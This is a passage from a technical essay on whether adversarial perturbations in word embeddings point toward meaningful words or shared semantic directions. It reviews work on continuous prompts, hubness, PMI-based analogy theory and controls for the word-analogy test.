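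That may be right, but one of their controls suggests that most of the benefit comes from choosing the weights by the gradient. Moving words towards randomly chosen neighbours gave an IMDB error of 6.69%, compared with 6.74% for completely random directions. Aiming at a real word therefore reduced the error by 0.05 percentage points, while choosing the weights by the gradient reduced it by another 0.61. The restricted perturbations seem to work because they keep enough of the gradient, and this would be true whether or not the gradient itself pointed towards anything meaningful.

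To learn whether free perturbations point toward real words, we would have to measure free perturbations themselves. We would compute the highest cosine between each one and the offsets to real words, and check whether it is higher than chance. In 256 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically differs from zero by about 0.06. The highest cosine between a given vector and ten random directions is about 0.1. With 87,000 directions, the size of Barham and Feizi's vocabulary, it is between 0.25 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, more than 90% of the perturbation's squared length comes from components perpendicular to the offset to the named word. Sato and colleagues say only that free perturbations "barely matched" the direction to any word. If so, *UNFORTUNETELY* was only the closest of many poor matches and does not describe the perturbation.

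### Prompts that can project to any text

The best evidence against reading meaning into nearest words comes from a different kind of vector. Researchers can adapt a language model to a task without changing the model by putting a series of extra vectors in front of each input and adjusting them until the model gives the right answers. These vectors are called a continuous prompt. Because they occupy the places of words, researchers can check which words they are closest to and whether those words describe the task.

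Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the closest words can be almost anything. They worked with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, mostly in a version with 774 million parameters. For each of five classification tasks, they searched for a prompt that solved the task while its nearest words spelled out a text chosen in advance. There were 62 such target texts, of which 32 were instructions for unrelated tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large collection of text. The search minimised

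task error(p) + γ × |p − e|² / L

Here p is the continuous prompt, e is the series of embeddings of the target text, and L is the length of the prompt in tokens (words or pieces of words). The first term rewards solving the task and the second rewards staying close to the target text. When γ is 0, nothing keeps the prompt close to the target text. When γ is large, the prompt becomes nearly identical to the target text and solves the task badly. Khashabi and colleagues found that a γ of 0.01 was a good compromise on every task. They started each search at the embeddings of the target text. Afterwards, they named each vector in the prompt by the token whose embedding had the highest dot product with it.

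| Task | Accuracy of a free prompt | Accuracy when held near the target text | Overlap with the target text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews, two classes) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five classes) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AGNews (news topics) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj (fact or opinion) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC (types of question) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

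The relative loss of accuracy is 2% or less on every dataset except TREC, where it is 2.3%. (An overlap of 94% generally means that one word differs.) One prompt gave 89.2% accuracy at sorting news stories by topic, and its nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. Another worked about as well as a free prompt for rating film reviews on the five-point scale, and its nearest words were a line of computer code.

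Khashabi and colleagues also wrote correct descriptions of the five tasks and used them as targets. The average loss was about 1.5%, the same as with irrelevant texts. So a prompt that projects to a description of its task performs no better than one that projects to irrelevant text, and a researcher who found the correct description among the nearest words would learn little about why the prompt works.

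They explain the result partly by geometry. If the closest other word to *purchased* is 2 units away, then every point less than 1 unit from *purchased* has *purchased* as its nearest word. That region contains infinitely many points, and they prove that the same holds for every word under any ordinary measure of distance. The rest of their explanation is that a deep network can respond very differently to points within one such region. In line with this, the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters.

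This result applies to adversarial perturbations only by analogy. A continuous prompt precedes every input in a task, and Khashabi and colleagues adjusted theirs over 2,000 steps. An adversarial perturbation changes the words of a single text, usually in one short step along the gradient. They also optimized their prompts to be misleading, so their experiment shows that such prompts exist but not how common they are among prompts that weren't optimized that way. The effect weakened when the prompts were very short. With four tokens, the overlap with the target text fell below 60%, and a one-word perturbation has even less room. Their projection is also a version of the end-point rule, so the result mostly doesn't apply to the direction rule.

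Even as an analogy, Khashabi and colleagues' experiment means that one can no longer assume that a vector whose nearest word is *worse* probably does what *worse* does. Anyone who wants to rely on the name has to show this for the vector in question.

### Words that are neighbours of too many points

Sometimes the nearest word is uninformative simply because it is near so many other points. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, describe how to measure this with the k-occurrence of a point x, which is the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. If neighbours were always mutual, every point would have a k-occurrence of about k. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points, called hubs, have far higher counts, while many others have counts near zero.

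Hubs arise because distances in high-dimensional spaces become nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, most were around 25 and none was below 20. When distances are this similar, a little noise can change which point is nearest. A point slightly closer than usual to the centre of the data tends to be slightly closer to all the other points, so it becomes the nearest neighbour of many of them without being meaningfully close to any.

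Image embeddings give an idea of how large the effect can be, though they are not word embeddings. In the least affected case measured in *GICDM* (2026), the top 1% of points appeared in lists of five neighbours more than four times as often as the average point, and 10% never appeared. Nielsen and colleagues found hubs of this meaningless kind when they compared the vectors that five language models use to score possible next tokens, and they expect the same for the embeddings of input tokens.

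Cosine similarity ignores length, so it mostly avoids the problem in simulated data centred on zero. In *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces* (2023), rescaling the vectors to length 1 reduced *k-skewness* from 11.62 to 0.37. This measures how lopsided the k-occurrences are, with 0 for a symmetrical distribution. But embeddings are often not centred on zero, and *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) proves that under certain conditions a point in the average direction remains a hub under cosine distance. The effect is weaker when the data form separate clusters, though it can return inside each cluster.

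In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) grouped the token embeddings of GPT language models into clusters of similar tokens. To see what each cluster was about, they looked for the token nearest to its centre. They repeatedly found the same few strange strings, such as *SolidGoldMagikarp*, *TheNitromeFan* and *cloneembedreportprint*, which had no connection with the clusters. These tokens rarely even belonged to the clusters whose centres they were closest to.

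Measurements of GPT-J, an openly available language model, help explain this. According to *Mapping the semantic void*, a post from December 2023, most of its 50,257 tokens lie at a distance of about 1 from the average of all the embeddings, and a few lie as close as 0.06. If a cluster's centre is 0.5 from that overall average, then by Pythagoras its members are typically about 0.87 from their own centre (the square root of 1 − 0.25), because they differ from one another in many directions that cancel out in the cluster's average. A token almost exactly at the overall average is only about 0.5 from the cluster's centre, which is closer than nearly all the members are. Yet it won't belong to this cluster if another cluster's centre is closer still.

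The usual explanation for the odd tokens is that they were in the models' vocabulary but hardly ever in the training text, so training barely moved them from their random starting positions. They lie near the average embedding in some models, but Rumbelow and Watkins found that in the largest GPT-2 they tend to lie as far from it as possible. A tester therefore has to look for hubs in each model separately.

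The direction rule also has this problem. The direction from an ordinary token to a central token is almost the same as the direction to the average of all tokens, so a perturbation that points mostly towards that average will be named after the central token. *UNFORTUNETELY*, a misspelling in capitals, probably occurred rarely in training, and it would be useful to know how many other perturbations in Sato and colleagues' model were given the same name. McCormick (2025), a researcher who compares the internal vectors of language models with their vocabularies, reports that the closest tokens are often either very frequent or very rare, and he filters them out. Filtering makes the lists easier to read, but the next word on the list is not necessarily a better description.

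Asking the model for a name doesn't solve the problem either. *Mapping the semantic void* had GPT-J complete a sentence that began with "A typical definition of" and then a vector that wasn't any token's embedding. When the vector was slightly displaced from the embedding of *hatred*, the model still defined hatred. With large displacements, it produced phrases such as "a person who is not a member of a particular group". The same happened with many other words and in random directions, and the phrases depended mainly on the vector's distance from the average embedding.

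### Checks before trusting a name

A tester who wants to report that a perturbation "moves *better* towards *worse*" can check the claim as follows.

1. Apply both rules in the classifier's own embedding space, with and without the original word, and report the cosine and the distance along with each name. Also give the length of the perturbation as a share of the distance to the named word. A step that covers 2% of the way needs a different description from one that covers 80%.
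2. Replace each perturbation with random vectors of the same length and name those by the same rule, from the same list of words. If the random vectors match their names about as closely as the real perturbations do, the names have no evidential value. Readability alone can't decide this, because a list of ten close neighbours makes random vectors readable too.
3. Count how often each word serves as a name, across the perturbations and across the random vectors. A word that turns up for unrelated originals is probably a hub. *scikit-hubness* (2019) is a free software package that measures hubs and offers several methods for reducing them, and the names should be computed again after such a correction.
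4. Add a little noise to the perturbation, and train the classifier again from a different random start. A name that changes under either treatment describes an accident of one model.
5. Put the named word into the sentence and run the classifier. If the error does not occur, the perturbation worked by some other route. If it does occur, ask human judges whether the correct label has changed, as it would with *better* and *worse*.
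6. Split the perturbation into the part that lies along the offset to the named word and the part perpendicular to it, and add each part separately to the original embedding. The name is a fair description of the cause only if the parallel part produces most of the increase in error. To allow for its shorter length, compare it with random directions of that same length.
7. Repeat Khashabi and colleagues' experiment on a small scale. Choose unrelated words at random, and search for perturbations of the original length that cause the same error but get those words as names. If the search nearly always succeeds, then the classifier's error puts almost no constraint on the name.

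## Which word relations can form a constant direction

Even when we can reliably name the relation between a word and its adversarial substitute, the perturbation is only one offset from one word. A semantic direction requires many word pairs with parallel offsets. Some relations cannot meet this requirement in any embedding, and we can work out which ones before running a test.

### Relations that lead back to the start

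Suppose a relation has a constant offset c, so that b = a + c whenever the relation takes word vector a to word vector b. If it also takes b to a, then a = b + c. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a = a + 2c, so c = 0.

Synonymy is symmetric. If *purchased* is a synonym of *bought*, then *bought* is a synonym of *purchased*, and the only constant offset c that fits both orders is zero. Small errors allow only a small offset. If the vector differences in the two orders are c + e₁ and c + e₂, then 2c = −(e₁ + e₂), so c is no longer than the average length of the errors.

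Relations that form longer loops have the same problem. "Next month" runs in only one direction, but twelve steps lead from January back to January, so 12c = 0 and c must be zero. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that the months form a circle, both in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and inside large language models. On an evenly spaced circle, the step from July to August points the opposite way from the step from January to February.

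Adversarial substitutions have a fixed order, with the original word first, so their offsets could be parallel even if every pair were synonymous. But that order comes from the attack. If an attacker mostly replaces everyday words with formal ones, any shared direction represents formality (or something that accompanies it) rather than synonymy.

The order of the words within each pair also matters when a tester takes synonym pairs from a thesaurus. In the last version of the toy space, the offsets from *bought* to *purchased* and from *helped* to *assisted* are (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. If the thesaurus lists the second pair as *assisted*, *helped*, the cosine becomes −0.8. With many pairs in arbitrary order, the average cosine is near zero even if they all lie along one axis. The tester therefore has to order the words in each pair by some independent criterion, such as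 judges' ratings of formality.

### What an offset records

To see which ordered relations can have a constant offset, we need to know what the numbers in a word vector stand for. The theory starts from pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur close together in a text. PMI is positive if they do so more often than they would by chance.

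Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word: w, which is the one people normally use, and c, which represents the word when it is a neighbour of another word. In a second paper from 2014, Levy and Goldberg proved that perfectly trained skip-gram vectors satisfy

wₓ · c_y = PMI(x, y) − log k

where k is the number of random words drawn for each real neighbour. If we write this equation for two words a and b and subtract, log k and the overall frequency of y cancel:

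(w_b − w_a) · c_y = log [p(y | b) / p(y | a)]

The offset from a to b therefore records, for every word y, how many times more likely y is to appear near b than near a. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, used this to prove a conjecture by GloVe's creators. They showed that, with perfectly trained skip-gram vectors, two word pairs have equal offsets exactly when these ratios match for every word in the vocabulary.

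Formality can have a constant offset only if replacing an everyday verb with a formal one changes the frequency of each neighbouring word, such as *warranty*, *court* or *mum*, by a factor that is the same for every pair of verbs. This condition is hard to meet. For example, if *warranty* is twice as common near *purchased* as near *bought*, but equally common near *assisted* and *helped*, then the offset from *bought* to *purchased* cannot equal the offset from *helped* to *assisted*.

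### Ethayarajh and colleagues' condition

Ethayarajh and colleagues also give a version of the condition that involves only the words in the analogy. They define the co-occurrence shifted PMI of two words as

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

and show that, under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as csPMI rises. Equal csPMI then means equal distance. Their theorem says that the pairs (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) form an exact analogy if and only if

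- csPMI(x₁, y₁) = csPMI(x₂, y₂), so that the two offsets have the same length;
- csPMI(x₁, x₂) = csPMI(y₁, y₂), so that the other two sides of the figure have the same length;
- all four points lie in one plane.

Every parallelogram meets these conditions, but so do some other figures. For example, the offset from (0, 0) to (3, 1) and the offset from (1, 1) to (4, 0) both have length √10, and their starting points are √2 apart, as are their end points. Yet the offsets are (3, 1) and (3, −1), so they differ in direction. The conditions are therefore necessary for an exact analogy but not sufficient, and only comparing the ratios for every neighbour shows whether the analogy is exact.

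The theorem also assumes that training is perfect, that each of the words is equally likely to recur near itself, and that a word's two vectors differ only in scale. Allen and Hospedales (2019) point out in *Analogies Explained* that making the two vectors equal is incompatible with the PMI values of ordinary texts, and a difference in scale alone would not remove the conflict. In real skip-gram vectors, the correlation between squared distance and negative csPMI was only about 0.5.

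Even so, the results supported one prediction, that analogies should fail more often when a relation's pairs have very different csPMI values, because their offsets then have different lengths. Across fourteen relations, the correlation between accuracy and the variance of csPMI was −0.70.

The theory also suggests that vector arithmetic may fail for words with several senses, because each word's vector combines the contexts of all its senses. For this reason, Ethayarajh and colleagues doubt that the arithmetic would work for "*open* is to *closed* as *high* is to *low*", although the analogy makes sense to a reader. Many adversarial substitutes are synonyms in only one of a word's senses, so the offset between the word and its substitute includes differences unrelated to the sentence under attack.

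### The paraphrase account and its failure

Allen and Hospedales tried to connect the arithmetic to meaning more directly. They say that one set of words paraphrases another if the same words occur around both. For example, *king* roughly paraphrases {*man*, *royal*}. For the analogy with *queen*, they claim that {*king*, *woman*} paraphrases {*queen*, *man*}, which means that the words around *king* and *woman* when they occur together are much the same as the words around *queen* and *man* when they occur together.

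They prove that

queen = king − man + woman + L[ρ + (σ_A − σ_B) − (τ_A − τ_B)]

where L is a linear map that turns a list of values, one for each neighbour y, into an embedding. The error terms are:

- ρ(y) = log [p(y | B) / p(y | A)], the paraphrase error, which is zero if y is equally likely near both sets.
- σ_A(y) = log [p(A | y) / (p(king | y) × p(woman | y))], which measures whether *king* and *woman* depend on each other when y is nearby.
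- τ_A = log [p(A) / (p(king) × p(woman))], which measures the same dependence without regard to y.

The terms for B have the same form. If *king* and *woman* depend on each other about as much as *queen* and *man* do, the σ and τ terms largely cancel, and the success of the analogy depends mainly on the paraphrase error. For *bought* and *purchased* to have the same offset as *helped* and *assisted*, passages with both *purchased* and *helped* would need roughly the same vocabulary as passages with both *bought* and *assisted*.

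Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, checked this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia, using analogies from the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS, 2016). Only 16% of the required word sets occurred together within a window of five words. The error terms are undefined for the rest, yet vectors trained on the same text with the same window reached normal scores on the test.

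For the sets that did occur, they ranked all 100 million pairs of common words by how well each pair paraphrased A. For the explanation to hold, B must rank near the top, but its average rank was in the millions for almost every relation and over 50 million for one.

The text was small, and sparse counts may have inflated the errors. But the vectors were learned from the same sparse counts, and the analogies still succeeded. The equation holds wherever its terms are defined, because it is a rearrangement of probabilities. Fournier and Dunbar refute only the claim that analogies succeed because the paraphrase error is small.

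### Attributes that act independently

A more promising explanation comes from Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. In their model, a word is a list of attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not, each with the value +1 or −1. Every attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by its own factor, which depends only on the values that the two words have for that attribute. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the PMI of two words is the sum of one term per attribute:

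f(a, b) = δ + η(a + b) + γab

Here a and b are the two words' values for the attribute, and δ, η and γ are constants that belong to it. Now change the first word's value from −1 to +1. Its PMI with the second word changes by

f(1, b) − f(−1, b) = 2η + 2γb

The first word's other attributes don't appear in this expression. Going from *man* to *woman* therefore changes the PMI with each neighbour by the same amount as going from *king* to *queen* does, so the two offsets are equal. In the model, this holds however strong the attributes are.

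The result holds even when the data are noisy or incomplete. Korchinski and colleagues added noise to a version with twelve attributes and deleted 85% of the words at random, and the analogies still worked. In Wikipedia data, they also removed the co-occurrences between paired words that exemplify a relation, such as *king* and *queen*, and accuracy hardly fell. The direction comes from how the attribute affects the whole vocabulary, which would also explain how Fournier and Dunbar's vectors could succeed when most of the required words never occurred together.

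Two theoretical papers reach similar conclusions. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* (2026) finds that when an entity's features can be recovered exactly from its vector, two pairs of entities can form a parallelogram only if they differ in the same features. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) extends the idea to whole sequences, whose representations it explains as combinations of elements and the positions they fill. In its trained models, vector arithmetic picked the right sequence 99.2% of the time.

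In Korchinski and colleagues' model, two words with identical attributes have identical vectors, so perfect synonyms have an offset of zero. Real synonyms differ in some way, but the model gives no reason for that difference to be the same from pair to pair. A constant direction requires pairs that all differ in the same single attribute, in a fixed order, and that attribute must affect the surrounding words in the same way whatever else the word means. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several senses, and attributes that apply only within some category, do not fit this simple model.

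### How accuracy varies by relation

The table shows how well vector arithmetic works for ten of the relations in Mikolov and colleagues' test. Ethayarajh and colleagues used skip-gram vectors from Wikipedia and added the offset of one pair to the first word of another. Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, used GloVe vectors and added the average offset of all the pairs in the relation. He also tried replacing the average offset with the rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, that best approximates it. The second column gives the median number of times the two words of a pair occur together in Wikipedia.

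| Relation | Co-occurrences | One pair's offset | Average offset | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and country (common countries) | 3,436.5 | 95.4% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| Singular and plural noun | 342.5 | 87.7% | 89.2% | 89.2% |
| Adjective and comparative | 194.5 | 87.2% | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| Male and female (family and royalty) | 1,855 | 83.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Adjective and superlative | 100.5 | 75.7% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
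| Verb and present participle | 334 | 66.3% | 84.8% | 90.9% |
| Present participle and past tense | 444 | 65.1% | 62.5% | 60.0% |
| Opposites | 49 | 55.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |
| Adjective and adverb | 46 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 43.8% |
| Country and currency | 19 | 9.2% | 26.7% | 30.0% |

These figures do not measure parallelism, because the analogy test can succeed for other reasons. The average offset also includes the pair being tested, which makes that column slightly too favourable.

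Opposites score much worse than plurals and comparatives. The opposites in this test are mostly pairs like *ethical* and *unethical*, always with the negated word second, so the symmetry argument does not rule out a shared direction. The two words in a pair also rarely occur together, and adjective-adverb pairs, which are about as rare, score equally badly. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that skip-gram fits PMI less accurately for rare combinations, so the low score may be due as much to scarce data as to the relation.

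The rotation did better than the offset on opposites, which is interesting because a reflection can swap two words, which an offset cannot do. But the advantage was only three pairs out of 29, and Ethayarajh fitted the rotation to the average offset in one direction only. To show that opposites are mirror images, one would have to show that the map that takes *ethical* to *unethical* also takes *unethical* back to *ethical*. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation*, Allen (2022) argues that different types of relation have different geometric forms, so a relation without a constant offset may still have a regular form.

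Unlike Mikolov and colleagues' test, BATS has two categories of synonyms and two of antonyms. Fournier and Dunbar note that success differs greatly between BATS categories, but they report no accuracies. They do report the average paraphrase error, which was 177 and 153 for the two categories of plural nouns and 169 and 185 for those of synonyms. So even if the paraphrase account were right about analogies in general, this error could not explain why plurals should share a direction and synonyms should not.

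A low score for synonyms would be hard to interpret because, as Petersen and colleagues point out, an analogy question may have many correct answers. If the expected synonym of *begin* is *start*, a simple scoring rule counts *commence* as a mistake.

### Shared directions and preserved labels

These results suggest that, in attacks on sentiment classifiers, the substitutions more likely to share a direction are also more likely to change the correct label. This is an inference from the theory and needs testing. Pairs that run from positive to negative, such as Sato and colleagues' *better* and *worse*, have a fixed order and differ in an attribute that many other words share. They are therefore much better candidates for a shared direction than synonyms in no particular order. But replacing *better* with *worse* often changes the correct label, in which case the substitution isn't adversarial.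 The closest synonyms are the least likely to change the label, but there is also the least reason to expect their offsets to agree.

The conflict is probably strongest in the classifier's own embeddings. Training on labelled reviews rewards the model for separating positive words from negative ones, so differences in sentiment should grow there. A tester who finds a strong direction in these embeddings should first check whether the pairs behind it still have the same correct label.

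The conflict also depends on the task. A news story about a company's *better* results is still a business story if *better* is replaced with *worse*. Antonym pairs could therefore share a direction without changing the label in topic classification, though most attackers forbid them because they change the meaning.

Even in sentiment classification, some relations may avoid the conflict, and inflection is the clearest case. Changing *film* to *films* rarely affects whether a review is positive, and plurals are among the most regular relations in the table. The order matters here too, because if an attack changed singulars to plurals as often as plurals to singulars, the offsets would cancel on average.

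Register, the difference between everyday and formal wording, is a less certain candidate. It has a natural order, and changing it usually preserves the label, but it can form a constant direction only if it changes the context in the same way for every pair. If *purchased* is typical of contracts and *assisted* of police reports, the two formal words appear with different vocabulary. The offsets might then share a component without being close to parallel.

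Words can also be ordered by intensity, as with *good* and *terrific*. Substituting a stronger word normally doesn't change whether a review is positive or negative, but it could change the correct label on a five-star scale. Comparatives and superlatives score well in the table, but they are changes of grammatical form, so their scores are weak evidence that pairs like *good* and *terrific* share a constant direction.

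The direction between words on a scale may also change along the scale. Karkada and colleagues show that when the co-occurrence of words depends on their distance along a scale, as it does for historical years, their embeddings lie on a curve. If words for degrees of praise behave like years, the step from *decent* to *good* may not point the same way as the step from *good* to *superb*, and a tester would have to compare pairs from the same part of the scale.

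## Running the analogy test with proper controls

Theory can suggest which relations might have a constant offset, but we have to measure whether a given collection of adversarial pairs has one. Mikolov and colleagues' analogy test is the obvious tool and takes only a few lines of code, but it can give the right answer even for pairs whose offsets have nothing in common.

### The formula

The test uses two word pairs, a and a*, and b and b*. The tester borrows the offset of the first pair, adds it to b, and searches the vocabulary for

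the word x with the highest cos(x, b + a* − a), where x is not a, a* or b

The answer is correct if x is b*. With adversarial pairs, a and b are words from the original texts and a* and b* are their substitutes. To test whether *helped* and *assisted* differ in the same way as *bought* and *purchased*, we compute helped + purchased − bought and check whether the nearest remaining word is *assisted*. We can test each pair using the difference from every other pair, so 50 pairs give 50 × 49 = 2,450 questions.

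A second version compares the substitutions with a known relation, such as singular to plural. Suppose an attack has replaced *film* with *films*. The tester adds films − film to *banana* and looks for *bananas* near the result, then does the same for other nouns on a list drawn up before the attack. The tester can also add the offset of a listed pair to an original word and look for the attacker's substitute. A list of paired everyday and formal verbs would allow the same test for formality.

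The formula makes some questions impossible to answer. If an attack replaced both *film* and *picture* with *movie*, then a* and b* are the same word, and the search excludes the right answer. *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors* (Rogers, Drozd and Li, 2017) describes this problem in BATS, where a question about the colours of snow and sugar has *white* as both a* and b*. A tester should remove such questions and report how many there were.

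### A correct answer from perpendicular offsets

In a constructed three-dimensional example, let b be (1, 0, 0), b* be (0.95, 0.31, 0), and the borrowed offset be (0, 0, 0.3). The true offset from b to b* is (−0.05, 0.31, 0). Its dot product with the borrowed offset is 0, so the two are perpendicular.

Adding the borrowed offset to b gives (1, 0, 0.3). This point has a cosine of 0.96 with b and 0.91 with b*. Once we exclude b, the answer is b*, provided no other word is closer. The opposite offset, (0, 0, −0.3), gives the same two cosines and so the same "correct" answer.

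The direction of the offset still has some influence, but the result also depends on which other words are nearby. If the vocabulary also contained a word at (0.9, 0, 0.44), its cosine with the landing point would be 0.99, and the search would return that word instead.

A correct answer means much more if b is allowed to compete. Let o be the borrowed offset, and let all word vectors have length 1. Then b* is closer than b to the landing point if

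(b* − b) · (b + o) > 0

For vectors of length 1, (b* − b) · b equals −|b* − b|²/2, so the condition becomes

(b* − b) · o > |b* − b|²/2

If the two offsets are equally long, dividing both sides by |b* − b|² shows that their cosine must be above 0.5, so the borrowed offset has to move b more than halfway to b*. In the constructed example it covers none of that distance, so b ranks above b*.

### Linzen's controls

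Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much of the test's success comes from nearness. He used the fourteen relations in Mikolov and colleagues' test and three sets of skip-gram vectors, trained on web pages and Wikipedia with context windows of two, five or ten words on each side. He compared the standard formula with versions that changed or ignored the offset.

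When Linzen allowed every word as an answer, the nearest word to the landing point was b in 93% of cases and a* in 5%. That left about 2% for all other words, including the correct one.

He then ignored the offset and took the nearest neighbour of b. With the middle-sized context, this solved 70% of the questions about plurals, and Rogers and colleagues note that the standard formula did only about 10 percentage points better. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still solved 45%. A high score on plurals may therefore show only that nouns lie close to their plurals. The versions without the offset did badly on superlatives, so the standard formula's success there is better evidence for a shared direction.

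These results also affect the comparison of adversarial offsets with known relations. The nearest neighbour of *banana* may well be *bananas*, so adding *purchased* − *bought* to *banana* could also return *bananas*. If that were enough to show that an offset encodes the plural, almost any substitution would qualify. The tester has to show that the offset from *film* to *films* produces plurals more often than unrelated offsets do.

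Linzen also reversed the questions, going from *debugging* to *debug* and from *screaming* to *scream* instead of the other way around. This multiplies both offsets by −1, so the cosine between them stays the same. If the test measured only whether offsets are parallel, its accuracy would not change. But accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, with larger drops for US cities and their states (from 0.69 to 0.17) and for the capitals of common countries (from 0.90 to 0.53).

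Linzen points out that each state has many cities, so different city-state pairs are unlikely to have exactly the same offset. This explanation doesn't apply to capitals, since each country normally has one. Across the relations, the changes in accuracy correlated at 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour version's score, which suggests that much of the effect comes from how close the expected answer is to b.

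The table gives the overall results for the three sets of vectors. The nearest-neighbour score is the standard score minus the reported gain.

| Context words on each side | Standard test | Nearest neighbour of b | Gain from the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The vectors that rank last on the standard score therefore give the best evidence for consistent offsets.

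### Allowing the question words as answers

*The word analogy testing caveat* (Schluter, 2018) reports a similar but smaller drop with 300-dimensional GloVe vectors. Allowing question words as answers lowered accuracy from 71.85% to 19.42% on Mikolov and colleagues' test, and from 61.64% to 11.85% on a set of 8,000 questions about grammatical forms. When the search returned a question word on the first test, that word was b 99% of the time.

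The drop was smaller for GloVe vectors with 50 numbers, from 46.24% to 30.43%. The 300-number vectors did better on the standard test but worse without the exclusion. Schluter also found that rescaling all vectors to length 1, which is common practice, changes the scores. The 300-number vectors scored 65.32% on the standard test without rescaling. Testers should therefore also report whether they rescaled the vectors.

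Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that the analogy accuracy of word2vec vectors trained on Google News fell from 0.74 to 0.21 when the question words were allowed as answers. They examined questions such as "man is to doctor as woman is to what?", which researchers had used to show gender bias. The standard formula gives *gynecologist*, but the answer is *doctor* when the question words are allowed. The usual word2vec code and gensim, a popular software library, exclude the question words automatically, and Nissim and colleagues believe many users don't know this.

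Schluter's argument that vectors which truly did well on analogies would not need the exclusion seems too strict. By the calculation above, two equally long offsets with a cosine of 0.4 would fail without the exclusion, although random directions in 300 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.2. A low score without the exclusion shows that the offsets are far from identical, but they may still have a component in common. The standard test, which uses the exclusion, can succeed even when the offsets have nothing in common.

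### How much the offset contributes

Levy and Goldberg tried the opposite simplification, searching only by the direction of the borrowed offset and ignoring distance. With skip-gram vectors, this solved 14.51% of Mikolov and colleagues' questions, compared with 62.70% for the standard formula. Levy and Goldberg also show that the standard formula is equivalent to adding and subtracting three cosines between words.

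An example from Levy and Goldberg shows how closeness between words can outweigh the relation being tested. The standard formula returns *Mosul*, another Iraqi city, as the word that relates to *Baghdad* as *England* relates to *London*. The cosine with *Baghdad* is 0.755 for *Mosul* and only 0.631 for *Iraq*, and the English pair contributes too little to make up the difference. Levy and Goldberg corrected this case by multiplying and dividing similarities instead of adding and subtracting them, which raised the overall score to 66.72%. But Rogers and colleagues later found that the multiplied version also works best when the correct answer, b* (here *Iraq*), is close to b (here *Baghdad*).

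The low score for direction alone does not prove that directions are useless. The search covered 189,533 words, and with so many candidates, some distant word will often point the right way by accident, as *banana* did in the toy space. Levy and Goldberg also tested both methods on ranking a given list of word pairs by how well they fitted a relation. Direction alone scored 44.77% on this task, and the standard formula scored 38.49%. They explain that the listed pairs were already related, so only the direction was left to judge.

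Adversarial pairs suit this test well if the tester has saved the candidate sets. The tester can then check which of the 50 candidates for *helped* has the offset from it most similar to purchased − bought. Random guessing would pick the attacker's choice 2% of the time. All the candidates are reasonably close to *helped*, so closeness helps much less in finding the attacker's choice than it would in a search of the whole vocabulary.

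Rogers and colleagues ran the standard test on BATS, which has 98,000 questions about 40 relations. Accuracy fell steadily as the distance between b and b* increased. Accuracy was about seven times as high for inflections, such as *follow* and *followed*, as for derived words, such as *continue* and *continuation*. They attribute this difference to distance, because inflected forms of a word occur in similar contexts, while words that differ in part of speech usually have vectors that are further apart.

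Distance can't explain another of their results. They kept *marry* as b and *remarry* as b*, and took the offset from each of ten other verbs to its *re-* form. Only the offset from *apply* to *reapply* gave *remarry*. Three others gave *marries*, three gave *marrying*, and the rest gave *fiancée*, *betrothed* and *eloped*. The distance from *marry* to *remarry* was the same every time, so the offsets must differ. But the margins were often small. With the offset from *invest* to *reinvest*, the cosine was 0.59 for *marries* and 0.57 for *remarry*, so a wrong answer does not mean that the offset was entirely unrelated to the one from *marry* to *remarry*.

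The same design works for adversarial pairs. The tester keeps *helped* and *assisted* fixed, adds the offset from each of the other pairs to *helped*, and records the rank of *assisted* each time. If *assisted* stays near the top with every offset, including those from pairs with no obvious connection, it ranks high because it is close to *helped*.

Montalvão (2022), in *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests*, expressed the two contributions in bits. One bit halves the number of possible answers, and picking one word from his vocabulary of 400,000 takes log₂(400,000) = 18.6 bits. He ranked b* among the neighbours of b, and then among the neighbours of the landing point. He treated a word at rank p as one of 2p − 1 equally likely answers and averaged the logarithms of these numbers, with a small correction.

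On Mikolov and colleagues' test, knowing that the answer was near b supplied 15.3 bits on average, and the borrowed offset added 1.8. The figures were 17.4 and 0.5 for plurals, and 12.4 and 5.1 for superlatives. This agrees with Linzen's finding that superlatives depend more on the offset.

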